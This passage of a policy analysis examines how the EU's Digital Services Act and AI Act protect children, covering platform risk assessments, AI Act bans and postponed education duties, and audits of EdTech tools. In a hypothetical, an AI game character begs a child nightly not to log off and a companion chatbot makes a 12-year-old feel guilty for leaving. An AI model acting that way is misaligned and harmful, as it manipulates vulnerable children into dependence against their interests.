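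The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), which covers reports from 19 platforms and search engines, contains similar criticism, though the institute does not campaign on children's rights. Snap devoted seven pages to well-being but mostly discussed content, and it left out its Quick Add feature, which can recommend adults to minors. TikTok presented its screen-time tool as a safeguard without examining whether it worked, and documents from American litigation show that its own staff expected little from such tools. YouTube did better by openly considering whether its design could cause behavioural addiction in children, but it also gave no evidence that its time limits reduced the risk.

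Platforms' risk ratings are hard to compare. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, a paper from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, Watolla (2026) found that Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and Meta on five, while Google uses no scale. Facebook rated child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before its safeguards and at tier 2 after them. Without data on the safeguards, an outsider can't tell whether the improvement is real.

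The Board is supposed to assess this material in a yearly report. Watolla criticises its first report, from November 2025, for summarising what others had written without assessing it, and for naming no best practices, although Article 35(2) calls for them. She also objects that the report covers only risks that had already materialised, but she has misread it. In the sentence she quotes, the Board says that the report does *not* present an overview of such risks.

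In its second report, the European Board for Digital Services counts risks to minors among the most prominent risks, and lists grooming, harmful content, unsafe account settings and addictive design. It again declines to call any measure a best practice, and cautions that a safeguard may be widespread because it is cheap. Eurochild says its observations about minors went into the first report, so agreement between Eurochild and the Board is not independent confirmation.

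The second report also supports Livingstone and Pothong's complaint about policymakers in general. The DSA lists the rights of the child and the protection of minors separately, but the Board's section on the rights of the child is one sentence referring readers to the section on protection. The Board explains that companies often group the two together. Google is a partial exception. The risks to minors it considered in 2025 included "unnecessary or disproportionate limitations on minors' access to Search", so it treated too much protection as a risk in itself.

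### The danger of a paper exercise

A company that assesses its own product has a reason to be lenient, whether it is conducting a CRIA or a risk assessment. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite Lisa Payne, a child policy consultant, who warned that officials can find CRIA a burden and use it "to justify decisions that have already been made". They also concede there is little evidence that CRIA benefits children's rights.

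The British experience they describe is not encouraging. Between June 2015 and May 2017, researchers could find only five CRIAs of bills by the UK government. The Scottish government published 18 in the same period, all with positive or neutral findings. Its policies may all have been good for children, but a process that never produces a negative finding is a weak test. Wales produced about 260 in five years, but the process became much less transparent once the government merged CRIA into a general impact assessment. Very large platforms could lose transparency in the same way if they merge the risk review into their Article 34 assessment.

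One reply is that a company can less easily use an assessment to defend a decision it has already taken if it has to assess a feature before launch and publish the result. The DSA requires this for features likely to have a critical effect on risks. Another reply is that outsiders check the work, though so far they have not checked it very well. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, neither TikTok nor its auditors considered whether its screen-time tool was effective.

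The institute's proposal that platforms disclose aggregated results from their product experiments is more promising. Platforms routinely show two versions of a feature to different users and compare the results. If a company had to publish how long 13-year-olds watched at night with autoplay on and with it off, outsiders could judge the safeguard even if the rest of the assessment was flattering. Eurochild asks for related figures, such as how often platforms recommend age-restricted content to children and how many families use parental tools. These figures would not cover every right in the Convention, and a company would still have to ask children about the rest.

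## How far the AI Act addresses children's rights

Unlike the DSA, the AI Act bases a company's duties mostly on what its AI system is for. A company that makes software for marking exams has many duties, because a mark can affect a pupil's future, while one that makes a general chatbot has few, however many children use it. The EU postponed the duties for exam software in July 2026, so they do not apply yet.

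### Bans and labels that already apply

The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age took effect on 2 February 2025. To enforce it, a regulator has to show that an AI system exploits a person's age, that this materially distorts the person's behaviour, and that it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The company need not have intended any of this. Suppose an AI character in a game begs a nine-year-old every evening not to log off. The character probably exploits her age and changes her behaviour, but the regulator would also need evidence of likely harm, such as lost sleep.

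The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices make such cases easier to argue. According to 5Rights' *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*, the Commission applies the ban to everyone under 18 and accepts that harm can build up over time. It also warns that chatbots that imitate people can make children emotionally dependent. 5Rights says several of these points came from its own proposals. The title overstates the law, though, because the ban doesn't cover exploitation that falls short of significant harm. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

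Article 5 of the Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons, so a school can't use webcams to score how interested its pupils look. 5Rights fears that the exception will allow intrusive surveillance, for example through systems designed for therapy. The worry is reasonable, since a school can describe a lot of monitoring as a safety measure.

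*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus", amended the AI Act to add its newest bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break the rule even if it did not build its system for that purpose, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it.

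Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and mark AI-generated content. These duties help children as much as everyone else. They do little about emotional dependence, because a child may know that she is confiding in a program and still depend on it.

### The postponed rules for schools

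Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the Act for education, lists four high-risk uses: deciding who gets into a school, evaluating what pupils have learned, assessing what level of education suits them, and detecting cheating during tests. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Schools will have to follow the providers' instructions, put someone in charge of oversight and keep logs.

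These rules include the Act's most direct duty towards children. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers "shall give consideration to whether" the system is likely to have an adverse impact on under-18s. This duty is weak on its own, because a provider could consider the question and answer no. But Article 9 also requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them to an acceptable level, so a provider that finds a risk to children has to act on it.

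Dreyer (2025), in *The AI Act, its Relation to Children's Rights in Digital Environments*, a legal report for the German children's charity Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk, explains that providers of AI systems used in education decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk and assess their own conformity with the Act. Outsiders will seldom check these judgements. A company could argue that its software only prepares the ground for a teacher's own marking and is therefore not high-risk, unless the software profiles pupils. Dreyer expects the status of many systems to remain uncertain.

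State schools, and private ones that provide a public service, will also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. Like a child rights impact assessment, it starts from rights, but it covers everyone the system affects and doesn't oblige the school to consult pupils. The Omnibus lets schools reuse parts of their data protection assessment for it. This saves work, but a school could focus on privacy and say little about pupils' right to education.

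| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions in schools | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to mark AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) |
| Bans on AI-made child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 |
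| High-risk duties in education, including consideration of under-18s and fundamental rights impact assessments | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as safety components of some toys | 2 August 2028 |

The EU's reason for the delay is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. That is fair, because a company can't easily show that it meets standards that don't exist yet.

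The rules will not cover every product even in December 2027. A grading system that a company puts on the market before then stays exempt until the company significantly changes its design. For systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include state schools, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, when a child who is 12 now will be 15 or 16. A company that sells only to private schools could in principle leave an old system unchanged and never have to comply.

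### A chatbot for homework and company

Maja, a hypothetical 12-year-old, uses a general chatbot on her phone. It explains fractions to her in the afternoon, and in the evening she tells it about her quarrels with friends.

The company must tell her she is talking to an AI system. It must also have reasonable safeguards against anyone using the chatbot to make sexual images of her. The ban on exploiting her age also applies. It wouldn't affect the help with fractions, but it could affect the evening conversations if the chatbot made her feel guilty for leaving and she began to withdraw from other people. The ban on inferring emotions does not apply, because she is at home.

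The high-risk duties do not apply to the chatbot either, and this is not because of any postponement. The chatbot was not designed to grade or select pupils, so it is not a high-risk system, and the company has no duty under Article 9 to consider its effect on under-18s. The separate rules for the general-purpose model behind the chatbot do not fill this gap. Dreyer notes that the Commission can add high-risk uses only within the areas already listed. Companionship is not one of them, so legislators would have to amend the Act to include it.

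If Maja's parents complain, the case will probably go to the AI Office in Brussels. Since the Omnibus, it alone supervises chatbots whose provider also developed the underlying model. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to act, which then has up to four months to say whether it will.

The DSA may not help her much. Article 28 covers online platforms, which store what users post and spread it to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that description. If she uses the same chatbot inside a social network, Article 28 applies, together with the Commission's guidance on AI features. If the network is a very large platform, the company must also include the chatbot in its systemic risk assessment, which the European Union treats as the starting point for supervising the chatbot under the AI Act too. If the Commission designated a standalone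 chatbot as a very large search engine, the systemic risk duties would apply to it, but Article 28 still would not.

Suppose Maja's school uses the chatbot to grade her essays. From December 2027 this would be a high-risk use, and the school could become the provider because it gave a general tool this new purpose. It would then have to document and assess a system it didn't build. The original company would have to help unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its chatbot into a high-risk system, which it could easily do in its terms. The school would do better to buy a dedicated grading product. The vendor would then have the provider's duties, and the school would oversee the grading and carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment.

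The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions made with high-risk systems. The EU has postponed the high-risk classification this right depends on, though not the right itself, so it is doubtful whether Maja could demand an explanation before December 2027.

### Livingstone on AI

Livingstone appears to have written little about the AI Act itself. *AI and children's rights* (Shekhawat and Livingstone, 2023), a guide to international guidance, drew attention to children's interests after the British government's AI Safety Summit. LSE's repository received the guide on 7 December 2023, two days before EU negotiators announced their agreement on the Act, so it can't be an assessment of the final text. Her more recent writing on AI is about other subjects. It includes a post on AI literacy, written with Mariya Stoilova for LSE's media blog, and an article about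 British data protection rules.

Livingstone does not mention the AI Act in her 2026 interview with UNRIC. She calls AI-generated sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which make a clothed person appear naked, among the most shocking harms to children. She also objects that companies are "hoovering up" children's data without consent to build language models, and that people with no expertise in education or childhood develop the tools.

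She is more cautious about other effects. She does not know whether companion chatbots will damage children's mental health in the long run, and she has seen no decline in young people's critical thinking. She notes that AI-assisted learning has helped some children with disabilities and calls it "promising", but she wants more research and will not yet say it is beneficial.

The EU has since banned the systems behind the first of these harms. It regulates the use of children's data mainly through data protection law, and the AI Act does not require chatbot companies to employ child specialists.

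### What her groups have found

Most European children now use generative AI, so a law on AI concerns most of them. Staksrud and colleagues surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries for EU Kids Online, and the network also interviewed 244 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 15 countries. UNRIC reports that 72% of the children used generative AI, ranging from 40% in Ireland to 94% in Austria, though it gives their ages as 9 to 17, which doesn't match the survey. The 72% figure doesn't show whether AI helps or harms children.

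The network published these results for Safer Internet Day in February 2026. According to LSE, the report asked policymakers to implement the AI Act with explicit attention to children's rights, safety and participation. In LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood*, Livingstone commented that AI was reshaping children's lives "but not equally" and could deepen existing inequalities. In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's rules for schools.

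In *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech*, Atabey, Ringmar Sylwander and Livingstone (2025) examined five tools that children in the UK use for education: Character.AI, Grammarly, MagicSchool AI, Microsoft Copilot and Mind's Eye. They tried the products, read the companies' policies and recorded which other firms were tracking users. They judged the tools by the UN Convention and UK data protection law, not by the AI Act.

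Each tool offered some benefit for learning, expression or accessibility, but the researchers concluded that none complied with data protection law. Livingstone gave examples in a notice to a researchers' mailing list. MagicSchool AI, marketed as "best for safety", exposed children as young as 12 to tracking by erotic websites. When children in the UK confided in some tools about their mental health, they got American helpline numbers they couldn't call. Grammarly wrongly flagged students' work as plagiarism.

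The AI Act might not have prevented even the false accusations. Its high-risk list covers software that detects cheating during tests, and an essay written at home is arguably not a test.

The finding on data protection is the researchers' own judgement, and regulators need not agree with it. The same team later compared the five tools with the 15 standards of the Age Appropriate Design Code, the UK data protection regulator's code for services that children are likely to use. In *(Un)fairness by design*, published by MediaLaws, they report that no tool fully conformed. But their table, which they call work in progress, has many question marks where companies had published too little information, and they could not judge the use of location data for any of the five tools. The tracking is better established because they observed it directly.

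### Whether other laws fill the gaps

Lawyers who have examined the Act from a child's point of view are mostly disappointed. Dreyer finds only a few indirect references to children's rights. The Commission and Parliament had proposed more, but negotiators deleted some of these references and replaced "children" with general terms such as "vulnerable groups" in others. They also dropped Parliament's proposal to class the recommender systems of large social media platforms as high-risk. The Cambridge chapter *How the EU Safeguards Children's Rights in the Digital Environment* urges legislators to stop treating children's rights as "a regulatory afterthought".

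Recital 48, on children's rights, supports their complaint. In the text reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, it describes the Convention and General comment No. 25 as requiring consideration of children's vulnerabilities and the "protection and care" necessary for their well-being. In Livingstone's terms, this covers protection and some provision, but not participation.

5Rights correctly objects that the Act doesn't require companies to design AI with children's best interests in mind. It also says that the Act considers children mainly as direct users and neglects decisions that others make about them with AI. This seems to be the wrong way round, because the high-risk list consists largely of such decisions, for example on school places, public benefits and medical triage. The Act does much less for children who use AI directly, like Maja.

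One reply to these critics is that the AI Act was always meant to work alongside other laws. Dreyer himself points out that data protection law also applies. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, that law requires a company that knows children use its service to explain, in language they can understand, what it does with their data. EU consumer law prohibits advertising that directly urges children to buy something, so a chatbot should not press Maja to take out a subscription. The DSA covers the recommender systems that negotiators left off the high-risk list.

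This reply is strongest on privacy. If the audit is right, the trackers in MagicSchool AI were already illegal, and a new duty in the AI Act would have added little. 5Rights similarly argues in *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* that existing British law can protect children if the regulator enforces it. The audit suggests that enforcement has been poor.

It is weaker on companion chatbots. A company could handle Maja's data lawfully, sell her nothing and still build a chatbot that she finds hard to leave. Atabey, Ringmar Sylwander and Livingstone argue that the data protection principle of fairness should mean more than avoiding harm, and that companies should have to show that their design supports children's rights. If regulators accepted that reading, they could question such a chatbot long before it caused significant harm. The proposed EU KIDS Act would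 address the problem more directly, since it includes rules on chatbots that act as friends to minors.
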